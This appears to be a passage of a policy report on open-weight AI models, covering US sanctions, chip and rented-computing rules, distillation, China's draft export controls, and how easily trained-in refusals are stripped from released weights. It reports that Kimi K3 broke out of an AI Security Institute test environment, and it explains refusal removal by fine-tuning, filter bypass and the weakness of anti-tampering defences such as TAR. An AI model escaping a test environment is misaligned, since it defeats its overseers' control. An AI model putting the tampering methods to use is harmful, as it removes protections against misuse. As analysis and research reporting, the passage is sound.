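Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Chinese companies that illegally copied American AI could be sanctioned or added to the Entity List. BIS opened an investigation into whether Chinese firms were getting restricted chips through unofficial channels. House Republicans had already drafted a bill in April that would direct the government to identify Chinese and Russian distillers and consider penalties (Bloomberg Government, *US House to Weigh Penalties on AI Model Copying by Chinese Firms*, 2026). On 24 July, Uren (2026) wrote in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that the administration seemed certain to list some Chinese technology companies.

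*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reported that, by mid-October, the Commerce Department had put no companies on the Entity List over distillation. Concern about relations with China may explain this, as it did in DeepSeek's case. An interagency committee approved DeepSeek for the list in 2025, along with more than 100 other companies that officials considered security risks, but the department did not publish the listings. According to AsiaOne's *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek*, the administration was trying to avoid escalating tensions with Beijing, which controls most of the supply of rare earth minerals. As of June 2026, the department had added no one to the list since October 2025, the longest gap in more than a decade.

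The department resumed blacklisting companies in November, but its target was the supply of chips. It listed Megaspeed, a Singapore company with links to Nvidia, and six other firms in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, according to Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026). The government will by default refuse applications to supply them. VOA's 3 December report on the pressure on Moonshot and Z.ai, *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), describes limits on computing and distillation but no sanctions on either company.

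An Entity listing probably wouldn't have kept K3 off Hugging Face. A listing cuts off a company's supplies, but it doesn't prevent the company from uploading a file or an American from downloading it. BIS listed Zhipu, now Z.ai, in January 2025, and the company has since published GLM-4.5, GLM-5 and GLM-5.2. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence joined the list in March 2025, as Space Daily's *US imposes trade restrictions on dozens of entities with eye on China* reported, and published the weights of its Emu3.5 model that October. The listings may have delayed these models or made them worse, but both organisations kept publishing.

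Treasury sanctions could hurt more than chip restrictions. They can freeze a company's American assets and forbid Americans to do business with it, and foreign banks tend to avoid anyone on the Treasury's list. In July, Moonshot was preparing to sell shares in Hong Kong within six months, at a reported valuation of about $50 billion. The threat of sanctions would probably have frightened its investors more than the loss of chips the company was already struggling to buy.

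But Bessent threatened to punish copying. He did not offer to leave Moonshot alone if it kept K3's weights private, so withholding them would have gained the company nothing. To stop a release, the United States would have to threaten punishment for that specific release before it happened, and be willing to drop the punishment if the developer complied. Officials have made no public threat of that kind to Moonshot.

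Sanctions are also legally weaker against published files. The 1977 law behind most of them, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, does not let the president block the import of "informational materials", such as books and films. In 2020 federal judges relied partly on this exemption when they stopped the first Trump administration from banning TikTok. Nobody has established whether model weights qualify. If they do, the Treasury could forbid Americans from paying Moonshot but perhaps not from downloading its Kimi models.

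### Why denying chips doesn't stop a release

Chip controls affect developers months or years before they publish a model. A developer that can't get enough chips trains smaller models or takes longer to train large ones. But publishing a finished model takes an internet connection and almost no computing power.

A shortage of chips may even encourage publication. If Moonshot lacks the hardware to serve customers worldwide, it can publish the weights and let cloud companies elsewhere supply the machines. This partly happened when Moonshot released K3. Alibaba's cloud unit said it could run the model on its own Zhenwu chips, and a platform built on Huawei's Ascend chips had also added support for it, according to Feng. Running a model on these chips is much easier than training one on them, so this doesn't show that Moonshot could have trained K3 without Nvidia chips.

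An essay in Lawfare argues that three years of chip restrictions produced no lasting Chinese disadvantage and that the gap with the United States narrowed. If so, the controls didn't stop Chinese progress, but they may still have slowed it. The controls have also changed with trade policy. According to another Lawfare article, the Trump administration banned sales of Nvidia's H20 to China in April 2025, reversed the ban a few months later, and in December announced that it would allow sales of the far more powerful H200. A Chinese developer planning a training run for next year therefore has good reason to expect to be able to get at least some chips.

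### The November rule on rented computing

Until recently, Chinese companies could avoid the controls by renting chips kept abroad. BIS (2026) announced an interim final rule against this on 15 November, and it took effect four days later.

The BIS rule measures computing power in total processing performance, or TPP. A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can do each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An Nvidia H100 does about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is roughly 15,800. The rule applies when a data centre gives customers covered by the rule access to more than 12 million TPP in total. That is about 760 H100s, close to the figure of 750 in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Newer chips are more powerful, so about 330 of them reach the limit, according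 to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*.

The rule covers customers with headquarters in Macau or in any of 22 countries that include China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. It also covers companies whose ultimate parent is in one of these places, so it would still apply if Moonshot rented through a subsidiary in Singapore. Renting through an intermediary is covered too. The rule exempts computing that a customer uses only for commercial recommender systems, such as the software that picks products for an online shopper.

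Anyone who exports or passes on advanced chips needs a licence if they know the chips are going to a data centre above the limit. In its explanation of what counts as knowing, National Law Review (2026) reports that BIS expects exporters to keep records of how the data centre checks its customers, including who directly or indirectly owns them. If the data centre can't or won't provide this information, the exporter has to resolve the problem before shipping.

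The rule also covers chips already installed. A data centre in Malaysia that bought its chips for local customers needs permission before it rents a large enough number of them to a Chinese company. Operators that were already serving such customers must get a licence by 17 February 2027 or risk losing future supplies. BIS will decide case by case, so some could get permission to continue.

Separately, exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever will use them. The US government thinks chips are more likely than usual to be diverted from these five countries. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports.

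Under the rule, a Chinese developer can still train a model that was impressive two years ago in one rented data centre without a licence, but not a current flagship. DeepSeek reported that the final training of DeepSeek-V3, its leading model at the end of 2024, took about 2.8 million hours of chip time on Nvidia H800s, which calculate as fast as H100s. A developer that stayed below the limit by using 750 chips would need about 3,700 hours, or five months, to do the same training. A model that needed ten times as much computing would take more than four years.

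Renting 700 chips in each of ten places won't solve this problem. The limit treats data centres as a group if a network links them to share work and data as a single system, and a training run spread over ten sites would need such a network. A developer could still use unlinked sites for separate jobs, such as small experiments or answering customers' requests, which would free more of its chips in China for training.

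### What the rule has slowed so far

After the announcement, Moonshot reportedly cancelled a $150 million deal to rent Nvidia B300 chips in an Indonesian data centre, according to Exame's *Chinesa Moonshot AI cancela acordo de US$ 150 milhões* (2026). The company has not confirmed this. It has usually put out a major release about every six months: K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026. A person familiar with its operations told Reuters that the interval could grow to a year or more if it lost all its overseas computing, and that K4 might not appear until about mid-2027.

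That forecast comes from one anonymous source and assumes a complete cut-off, which hasn't happened. Moonshot is looking for more capacity in Europe and plans to ask Chinese chipmakers about using their processors for training. Capacity in Europe won't help much if officials enforce the rule, because the limit applies worldwide. Chinese chips could work eventually. Paul Triolo, a consultant who follows the Chinese industry, told VOA that China still struggles to supply enough chips for training, and that 2027 will be a critical test of whether Huawei's systems can sustain long training runs. He thinks Moonshot and Alibaba depend more on overseas Nvidia chips than their rivals do. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the gap with American models to widen in the near term, but he expects Chinese developers to become less vulnerable to foreign restrictions over time.

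The rule could therefore delay the release of K4 by delaying its training. It can't stop Moonshot from publishing K4 once it is trained, and it has no effect on K3 or K3.1 Pro, whose weights are already public. A six-month delay would still matter. If the rule doubled the time between Moonshot's flagship models, defenders would gain about as much time as the gap US evaluators measured this year between American and Chinese models.

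The delay may not be dependable, however. China's foreign ministry says the rule violates understandings between the two countries and has promised "necessary measures." Rush Doshi, who handled China policy in the Biden White House, thinks the administration acted because of a scandal at Nvidia. If he is right, the rule may not reflect a settled policy, and the administration could trade it away as it did the H20 ban.

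### Blocking distillation

American companies can also make their models harder to copy, without waiting for the government. Anthropic said in September that it had seen nearly 200 million exchanges with Claude linked to suspected distillation, which it attributed to Chinese developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. OpenAI said it had stopped an attempt to extract its models' protected reasoning, and connected part of it to people associated with Moonshot. These are the companies' own figures and attributions, and the number of exchanges doesn't show how much any Chinese model improved as a result.

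The reasoning a model writes before its answer is often the most valuable thing to copy, because another model can learn the method from it as well as the result. In October, Anthropic added a function that stops users from changing earlier parts of a conversation, which makes it harder to trick the model into revealing this reasoning, according to Zhou. Anthropic also separated its models more strictly from one another.

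Some evidence suggests that such measures work. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model of about three trillion parameters, in November. It missed the date partly because of better safeguards against distillation, one source told Reuters, and the new computing limits could delay the model until 2027. Z.ai instead released GLM-5.4, which is built on an existing model about a quarter the size of GLM-5.5, and says a new design lets it match models with two to three trillion parameters. If that is roughly true, Z.ai has found a partial substitute for both computing power and distillation.

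As Anthropic's and OpenAI's models became harder to distil, Moonshot turned to models from Google and Meta, a source told Reuters. This is the weakest-link problem again, since a developer that wants training data needs only one good model whose provider doesn't notice the distillation. Meta makes the problem worse by publishing weights, because anyone can download Muse Spark Open and generate as many answers as their hardware allows.

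Even with perfect safeguards against distillation, a Chinese developer would decide whether to publish its model. The safeguards would mostly affect the smaller updates between flagship models, which depend on post-training, as Chan told VOA. The developer would then publish a weaker model than it had planned, or publish later. That helps if the missing ability is dangerous, such as finding software flaws, but distillation usually improves many abilities at once, so outsiders can't choose which ones to block.

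### What a ban at home would look like

The United States could instead give up on influencing Moonshot and forbid Americans to use its models. Supporters of restrictions point to weak safeguards. CNAS (2026) writes that in a test by CAISI, the US government's AI evaluation centre, one DeepSeek model complied with every request for help with hacking and online scams, while comparable American models refused nearly all of them. But people who already break the law to commit fraud are unlikely to obey a ban on using DeepSeek. The test results are a better argument for testing models before American businesses rely on them than for a ban.

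*Where the Weight Lies* (2026), a Lawfare article by Meyers, Jennifer Tridgell and Chinmayi Sharma, discusses what a ban on open-weight models would look like, whether anyone could implement it, and what it would mean for digital sovereignty. Whether a ban is feasible depends heavily on what it covers.

A ban on hosting would be the easiest to enforce. It would require cloud companies and Hugging Face to stop offering Kimi to Americans. There are few of these companies, they have lawyers, and inspectors can check their catalogues. Small firms that rent access to Kimi would have to switch models, and Moonshot would lose the fees that large hosts owe under its licence.

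Banning business use would be harder. The Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea* asks how a ban would treat an American company that runs a Chinese model on its own servers, a Chinese model that an American start-up has improved, or a modified version hosted in Europe. To find models running on private servers, officials would have to rely on audits and informers. A start-up may also fine-tune a Chinese model such as Kimi, rename it and mix it with other models, so the law would have to specify how much Chinese origin makes a model illegal to use, and somebody would have to detect that origin.

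A ban on downloading or keeping the weights would also apply to hobbyists, and it would raise the unsettled question of whether weights are speech. It would be practically impossible to enforce without inspecting private computers or blocking foreign websites and torrents.

Senator Josh Hawley's earlier bill, which was meant to cut American ties with Chinese AI, shows the risk of defining AI too broadly. According to an analysis in Lawfare, its definition would have covered search engines, weather models and, inadvertently, all software. A narrower definition would avoid this mistake, but officials would still have to decide what to do about derivatives.

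So far the federal government has mainly restricted its own purchasing. Many policy writers want something between that and a ban. MacCarthy and an essay in Just Security both propose letting Chinese models into the American market if they pass the same safety tests as American ones. This would give Moonshot a reason to build better safeguards, if it cares about that market.

Chinese models do have American customers. They have made up at least 30 per cent of business use on OpenRouter every week since February, and Uber and Airbnb have acknowledged using some of them, according to Singh. Losing these users would reduce Chinese developers' revenue and prestige, but the developers have other reasons to publish. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) credits openness with winning them trust and worldwide adoption, at some cost in revenue. Sharma describes a strategy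 of giving the weights away and selling the services and equipment around them, much as Huawei built its telecoms business abroad. That strategy doesn't require American customers. A US ban might even help it by reminding other countries that Washington can cut them off from hosted American models, which would give governments worried about digital sovereignty a good reason to download Chinese models such as Kimi.

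A ban of this kind would not stop Moonshot from publishing its models or prevent misuse outside the United States. Semafor's technology editor thinks you "can't stop software at the border" and should strengthen your own defences.

### The UAE is more exposed to American pressure

Abu Dhabi's government set up both the Technology Innovation Institute, which makes Falcon, and MBZUAI, which makes K2. A few officials could therefore decide whether either one releases its models. These officials also have a much stronger reason than Moonshot to listen to Washington, because the UAE doesn't make advanced chips and its AI plans depend on American ones.

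Falcon has relied on American hardware for years. The institute trained Falcon 180B, released in 2023, on up to 4,096 Nvidia chips rented from Amazon's cloud. Exporters need a US licence to send advanced chips to the UAE, and the November 2026 rule kept that requirement. The rule's limit on remote access doesn't apply to the two institutions, since neither is headquartered in a covered country, but it would apply to an Emirati data centre that rented large numbers of chips to Moonshot.

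American pressure has changed Emirati policy before. G42, Abu Dhabi's leading AI company, used to work closely with Chinese suppliers. US officials objected, and G42 agreed to remove Huawei equipment from its systems. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the company under a security agreement that both governments backed.

Much larger deals followed. In May 2025 the two governments announced a five-gigawatt data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi, and Reuters reported a preliminary plan to let the UAE import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, a fifth of them for G42. That November the Commerce Department approved the export of the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300 chips to G42. That is more than a hundred times the 330 newer chips that, according to VOA, a data centre may rent to Chinese customers without a licence.

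The announced conditions of these deals concern security, reporting and keeping the chips away from China. None of them restricts what an Emirati developer may do with a model it has trained. The licences are not public, so there could be a private promise to restrict releases, but that is unlikely because MBZUAI published K2 Horizon ten months after the approval for G42.

The United States could add such a condition, for example by requiring Emirati developers to give US evaluators any model trained on licensed chips and to wait for the results before publishing the weights. Compliance would be easy to check because any publication would be visible immediately, and Washington could delay the next chip shipment if the UAE broke the agreement. US officials have no comparable leverage over Moonshot.

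| Means of pressure | Chinese developers | UAE developers |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Restricted already, with Huawei as a partial substitute | Still arriving under US licences that officials could delay |
| Rented computing | Limited by the November rule | Available, often from American cloud companies |
| Entity List | Z.ai kept publishing after its listing | A listing would endanger the chip deals |
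| Ability to retaliate | Strong, especially through rare earth minerals | Weaker, mainly through investment in the United States |
| Who decides on release | Companies, under a government that competes with the US | Institutions of a government that cooperates with the US |

The UAE could still get around a condition on chips. It could train on chips that had already arrived, or build on another developer's weights, which takes far less computing. MBZUAI and G42 took the second route in September 2025, when they built the 32-billion-parameter model K2 Think on Alibaba's Qwen2.5. The UAE could also go back to Huawei, though Huawei doesn't yet make enough chips to meet Chinese demand.

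The United States has so far shown little interest in using this leverage against open models. It wants other countries to build on American technology, and an Emirati model trained on Nvidia chips competes with Kimi for the same users. Even if the UAE promised to withhold K2, that would prevent very little misuse while stronger Chinese weights are available. The largest version of K2 Horizon has less than a seventh as many parameters as Kimi K3. Size is only a rough guide to ability, but the UAE is unlikely to be the first to publish a dangerous capability. If it were about to, the United States could probably persuade it to wait.

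## Whether China will restrict its own releases

The US government can punish Moonshot over chips or distillation, but the Chinese government can tell the company not to publish a model. A developer's own government can forbid a particular release before any copies exist, and lift the ban later. Its courts and police can also reach the developer's founders, staff and offices.

In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) has no doubt that the Chinese government can stop its companies from releasing weights, "whether through legal or other means". He infers that officials didn't see DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk. The legal means are broad. According to a legal analysis on Mondaq, article 20 of China's Foreign Trade Law lets the commerce ministry temporarily ban the export of a technology that isn't on any control list, if the State Council (the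 cabinet) approves.

Chinese regulators may still have power over a company that moves abroad. In December 2025 Meta agreed to buy Manus, a Chinese start-up that had moved to Singapore. ChinaTalk recounts that reviews by China's commerce ministry and planning agency led to the deal being reversed.

Chinese officials have at least considered stopping releases. In July 2026 Reuters reported that the commerce ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss curbs on foreign access to their best models. The options included barring public release, according to CNAS. TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* (2026) summarised a *Financial Times* report from later that month that the ministry was consulting companies about wider controls. The ministry published its proposal on 16 October.

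### What is in force and what is still a draft

Announcement 48, which the commerce ministry issued with the Ministry of Science and Technology, proposes adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to China's catalogue of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. The additions are not yet in force, but the announcement also requires companies to register before they export any of the 40. That requirement took effect on 16 October and lasts until the revised catalogue replaces it.

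A company registers by telling the ministry who is exporting and receiving the technology, which country it is going to, what it is for and how much it is expected to earn, according to 經濟通's *《中國要聞》商務部、科技部：擬禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物醫藥、光伏三個領域40項技術* (2026). A company must register if it sells ownership of a listed technology to a foreigner or allows the technology to be used abroad. *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, gives the licensing of model weights as an example of allowing use abroad, and stresses that registration is different from an export licence. ChinaTalk found no earlier revision of the catalogue that came with a registration order, and thinks officials want better data before they decide what to license.

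Comments on the proposal closed on 15 November, and China does not appear to have issued a final version by early December. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), dated 3 December, still calls it a proposal, but this is weak evidence because the firm seems to have written the article before comments closed.

The details could still change. The ministry published an earlier draft revision in late 2022 and didn't finish it until December 2023. After hearing from industry, it narrowed or clarified some of the new entries on frontier technology, according to *因时而变* (段, 鲁 and colleagues, 2024). A smaller revision in 2025 took about six months.

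### Which models the draft would cover

The draft would require a licence to export the core technology of any large model that meets at least one of three tests:

- its developer used at least 10²⁶ operations to train it;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- it ranks in the global top ten in certain respects at the time of export.

Core technology includes the weights, important checkpoints (copies saved during training), the source code and the architecture.

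Kimi K3 and Moonshot's earlier K2 show how the tests would work. K2 has about a trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion for each token, and Moonshot trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens. Training took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, by the rule of thumb of six operations per active parameter per token.

| Test | Kimi K3 | A new model like K2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ operations | No, the largest Chinese training runs used about 2 × 10²⁵ | No, about 3 per cent of the threshold |
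| 2 trillion parameters | Yes, it has 2.8 trillion | No, it has about 1 trillion |
| Global top ten | Very probably, since it led a coding ranking in July | Depends on the ranking and the date |

The first test currently covers no released Chinese model. To reach its threshold, a developer would have to train a model like K2 on about 520 trillion tokens, more than thirty times as many as Moonshot used. ChinaTalk explains that developers short of chips often build models that use only a fraction of their parameters at a time, so counting training operations understates how capable these models are. The second test therefore fits Chinese models better, but a developer can avoid it by keeping a model to 1.9 trillion parameters. More models will probably exceed the second threshold anyway. Alibaba said in September that it planned models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters, according to The Straits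 Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).

The top-ten test is much vaguer. It counts overall performance, specialised abilities, safety, training efficiency and how often people use a model, and the draft doesn't name a ranking body. A cheap model of modest ability could qualify because it is popular. It could also fall out of the top ten a year later, and its developer could then publish it without a licence unless another entry covered it.

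Some models could need a licence for other reasons. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) lists separate entries for models trained on "important data", a category in Chinese data-security law, and for technology that uses AI to find software vulnerabilities. The draft would also ban the export of AI technology that generates malicious code and disguises it from antivirus software, if it could attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. Akin lists no AI entry for helping to make biological weapons, so a smaller model with that ability might need no licence.

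### A brake on releases or a register of them

The draft excludes AI technology that is already public, such as downloadable weights or methods described in academic papers. Moonshot published K3's weights in July, so the new catalogue wouldn't apply to them even though the model passes the second test. ChinaTalk points out that this gives companies a reason to release large models before the rules become final.

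In answers reprinted in IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026), the commerce ministry also says that open-sourcing AI technology will qualify for automatic licences and similar measures, so that in most cases a company can go ahead as soon as it files. Akin explains that this treatment applies to technologies on the restricted list. A company whose model fell under the ban on malicious code couldn't count on it.

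Unlike the American rules, the Chinese draft would treat publishing a covered model for the first time as an export that needs a licence, even if officials approved every application.

If officials always grant one, the catalogue will only be a register of releases. Ten Chinese laboratories would still decide separately whether to publish, and the ministry would hear about their decisions slightly earlier. If officials can delay or refuse, the government will make the final decision on each covered model.

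The evidence so far suggests that China is registering releases rather than blocking them. On 22 October a social-media account run by China's state broadcaster said that DeepSeek and MiniMax, another leading developer, had registered and then completed open-source releases and licensing abroad, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*. The process took at most six days. State media obviously wanted to reassure the industry, but an official who intended to block releases probably wouldn't have advertised how easy they were. Neither company had a model above 2 trillion parameters when ChinaTalk checked in October, so they may have registered because of the top-ten test or one of the other entries, or to be safe.

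The proposal also suggests that China's main aim is not to keep model weights away from foreigners, because it would restrict private deals more tightly than open publication. Z.ai would apparently need an ordinary licence to give the unpublished weights of a covered model to one American cloud company, but it would get an automatic licence to publish them for everyone, including criminals.

The ministry could still use the register to restrict releases. It hasn't published all the details of the promised automatic licence, and Jincheng Tongda & Neal warn companies not to treat it as an exemption that already applies. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, thinks Beijing is still allowing open releases while making clear that it can stop them. CNAS, in *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, likewise took the draft as a sign of a potential shift. A register makes such a shift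 easier because officials learn about a release before it happens. But the registration details don't include safety test results, so officials may not learn how dangerous the model is.

### What companies had changed by November

Some Chinese developers became more cautious without being ordered to stop publishing. On 17 November the journalists Ding and Anderson reported that Alibaba had launched its newest flagship Qwen model without releasing its weights. Tencent had reduced the offensive cyber functions of Hy4 before releasing it, and Moonshot had taken a similar approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro.

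Ding and Anderson connect these changes to the proposed export ban on malicious-code technology. This is plausible, because removing a model's offensive skills makes officials less likely to put it on the banned list. But the proposal can't be the whole explanation, because Z.ai had already reviewed the security of GLM-5.3 and warned organisations about vulnerabilities in their systems before publishing the weights in August, two months before the proposal was announced. Developers also had other reasons to worry about hacking. Kimi K3 had broken out of a test environment run by the UK's AI Security Institute, and in October the security company CrowdStrike said hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries.

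Alibaba's decision to withhold the weights of its new Qwen model is harder to interpret. The draft can't have forced that decision, since Moonshot published a model with 2.8 trillion parameters in the same month. Alibaba also has a large cloud business, which earns more if customers can't run the company's best model elsewhere. And the new Qwen is a preview, so Alibaba may still publish the final weights.

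Removing a model's cyber skills addresses misuse more directly than a licence does and leaves its other skills available. Xiaojian Li, who founded the AI safety company Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that this approach offers a good balance of cost and effectiveness but can't eliminate the risk. Users may be able to train the skills back in.

State-owned companies are also still publishing models. In late November China Telecom described training Xing4.1-Preview, an open-weight model with 285 billion parameters, on 8,192 Huawei chips, according to unwire.hk's *中國電信用華為晶片預訓練 Xing4.1-Preview 動用 8,192 顆* (2026). The model is far below the parameter threshold, but its release would be odd if the government had turned against open weights in general.

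### Beijing's reasons to hold back

The commerce ministry gives security as its first reason. It says that AI able to write and disguise malicious code could threaten critical infrastructure, defence and government systems if "non-state actors or malicious entities" obtained it. Criminals can use a Chinese model to attack a hospital in Chengdu as easily as one in Chicago, so the Chinese government has a selfish reason to care about misuse. Webster thinks cyber threats to Chinese interests could eventually turn officials against open releases. In August he saw no sign that this had happened, and an assessment by the US and British governments still put Chinese models well behind the frontier in offensive hacking.

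Webster doubts outsiders' common prediction that Beijing will stop open releases because dissidents could use the models to organise. A dissident would still have to reach people through platforms that check identities and monitor users, and the most capable models can need millions of dollars in hardware to run at full capacity.

The government also wants to protect Chinese technology. *China's dynamic adjustments to its tech export management*, published in the Communist Party's Global Times, complains that a leading Chinese AI video company closed its Shenzhen entity and moved its team and technology to the United States after American rules made US investors wary of Chinese AI firms. Controls on foreign ownership would help prevent such moves, as they would have in the Manus case. This concern gives the government little reason to stop companies from publishing weights, because a company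 that publishes them can still keep its training data and code secret.

That could change if Chinese models reach the frontier. A laboratory that is eight months behind its American rivals gives them little by publishing a model, but it would give away much more if it caught up. Charles Li, an analyst at the cybersecurity firm TeamT5, told Ding and Anderson that as the gap narrows, Beijing increasingly sees the hacking abilities of its best models as strategic assets. Restricting those models to keep them from the US government would also keep them from criminals.

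### Beijing's reasons to keep publishing

Open weights have put Chinese technology into countries that would hesitate to depend on a Chinese company's servers. Rakuten AI 3.0, a partly government-funded model launched in March as Japan's largest, turned out to be built on DeepSeek V3. Singapore's national model, Sea-Lion, is built on Qwen. Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* gives both examples. *Two Loops* (2026), from the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress on China, describes a cycle in which wide use abroad helps developers improve their models, which then attract more users.

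Publishing model weights also eases China's shortage of chips. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* calls support for open weights a hedge against American export bans.

At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July, President Xi Jinping urged countries to "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". He then called for stronger awareness of risk and for AI that stays secure and controllable, and he closed by asking for better protection against loss of control. The phrase about open source dates back to a 2017 government plan, before large language models existed. Reading the speech as a whole, Webster concludes that officials want both openness and control and haven't decided what to do when the two conflict. Some observers instead concluded that China had committed itself to publishing models whatever the risks.

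The day before the speech, 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which will be based in Shanghai. The commerce ministry has promised the organization's members easier access to controlled technology. For models, that promise is valuable only if China keeps some of them unpublished, because anyone can download public weights. Beijing therefore has a reason to hold back its best models if it wants to reward friendly governments, but suddenly halting releases would damage their trust. Lawfare reports that Malaysia values Chinese open weights as "something you can control", and it would have less reason to see them that way if China withheld the next version.

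For now, Beijing seems to think the benefits of openness outweigh the risks. The government can get much of the security it wants by letting companies publish models that are weaker at hacking and keeping a few exceptional ones on Chinese servers. The draft makes the second option easy, because foreigners could use even a covered model through an app or API without an export licence, as they would never receive its weights.

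### What would show that the policy had changed

The final catalogue will be the first evidence of whether China will restrict its own releases. If it drops the automatic licence for open-source releases, or makes the licence depend on a safety test, the ministry will be able to delay or block them. If it keeps the automatic licence, how officials use it will matter more than the wording. A formal refusal or a temporary ban on a named model under article 20 would prove that China is restricting releases, but the ministry might never announce either.

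A late release of Moonshot's K4 or Z.ai's GLM-5.5 would be weak evidence that China is restricting open weights, because the American limits on rented computing could delay both models anyway. Better evidence would be a finished model that customers can use through an API while its weights stay private, since a shortage of chips for training couldn't explain why the weights were withheld.

A company might still withhold one such model for commercial reasons, as Alibaba may have. If Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek all withheld their flagships within a few months, that would be stronger evidence of a restriction, because they have built their reputations on publishing their models and don't have Alibaba's cloud business to protect. If they also kept releasing models just below 2 trillion parameters, the catalogue would be the most likely cause.

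## Whether safeguards can hold once an individual has the weights

Even if Beijing stopped all new releases, people would still have the models that Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek have already published. On a private computer, the only safeguards left are the ones the developer trained into the weights, so it matters a great deal how hard those safeguards are to remove.

### Why refusals come off so easily

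A language model learns a great deal during pretraining, some of it from biology papers and discussions of computer security. The developer then trains it on example conversations, a much shorter stage in which it learns to refuse harmful requests. This second stage changes the model's responses far more than its knowledge, so a model that refuses to explain how a toxin works has usually still learned how it works.

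Someone who wants to remove the refusals can use the same kind of training that produced them, with examples of compliance instead. They don't have to teach the model any chemistry. This is why tampering costs far less than building a model, and why it sometimes happens by accident, as when a company weakens a model's refusals by fine-tuning it on harmless documents.

Filters are even easier to avoid. Some developers publish a separate filter along with their weights, as Meta has done with Llama Guard, and a bank that runs a chatbot for its customers has good reason to install it. But the model works just as well without the filter. A developer could write software that won't start unless the filter is running, but anyone with the files can delete that check or load the weights with other software.

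Removing refusals has also become much more common. In May 2026 Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 models altered with one popular technique for doing this, up from about 600 in 2024, according to WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026). Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, said that the job used to take a senior data scientist and that anyone with a $400 laptop can now do it. Free software can do the work automatically in a few minutes. A cheap laptop can handle only small models, but people with better hardware can alter the large ones and share the results.

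These are counts of altered models, not crimes. Many of the 6,000 are probably versions of the same few originals, and plenty of users just want a model that will write violent fiction or discuss a security flaw. But the numbers do support Tse and colleagues' point that only one person has to do the tampering.

### Training a model to resist tampering

In 2024 Tamirisa and colleagues tried to make refusals last with a method called tampering attack resistance (TAR). During training, the developer repeatedly simulates an attack on the model, measures how harmful the attacked version is, and adjusts the original weights so that the next attack is less effective. A second objective keeps the model's answers to ordinary questions close to what they were.

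Papers introducing TAR and later defences often report that they withstand thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning, where a step is one update of the weights. But a review cited in *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) found that even the best last only several hundred steps when other researchers attack them. Inventors choose which attacks to test and how hard to push them, while an attacker can keep changing the settings until something works.

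*TamperBench* tested 21 open-weight models, none larger than about 8 billion parameters, against the same nine kinds of tampering. For each pairing of a model and an attack, software tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful result. Harmfulness is a score from 0 to 1 that rises when answers to dangerous requests are compliant, specific and convincing.

Hossain and colleagues counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90 per cent of its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. A model that agrees to everything but has lost most of its abilities is little use to a criminal, so without that condition the results would exaggerate the danger. When the researchers let the software maximise harmfulness alone, Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 59 per cent to 18.

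Even with the condition, all 21 models scored above 0.74 under at least one attack. The most effective attack averaged 0.84 across the models, and plain fine-tuning on harmful examples averaged 0.82. In a smaller trial, larger models were no more resistant. Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93 after fine-tuning on only 64 examples, while the 8-billion-parameter version reached 0.83.

The researchers also applied seven published defences to Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. With no added defence, Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged 0.85 under malicious attacks and scored about 0.45 on MMLU-Pro.

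| Defence | Harmfulness after malicious attacks | Cost to general ability |
|---|---|---|
| Booster, CRL, RSN-Tune, SDD | Within 0.04 of the undefended model on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B | Varies; Booster took 0.14 off the MMLU-Pro score of Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
| CTRL, T-Vaccine | Still 0.70 or higher | On the Llama models, MMLU-Pro fell from 0.38–0.46 to 0.07–0.09 |
| TAR | 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, no improvement on the other two | A version released by TAR's inventors scored about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro |

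MMLU-Pro questions have up to ten options, so a model that guesses gets roughly 0.10. CTRL and T-Vaccine therefore left the Llama models about as good as guessing and still didn't make them safe. TAR did somewhat better, but no developer would publish a model that had lost more than half its score. (Part of TAR's drop came from answers in the wrong format, though most of it came from wrong answers.)

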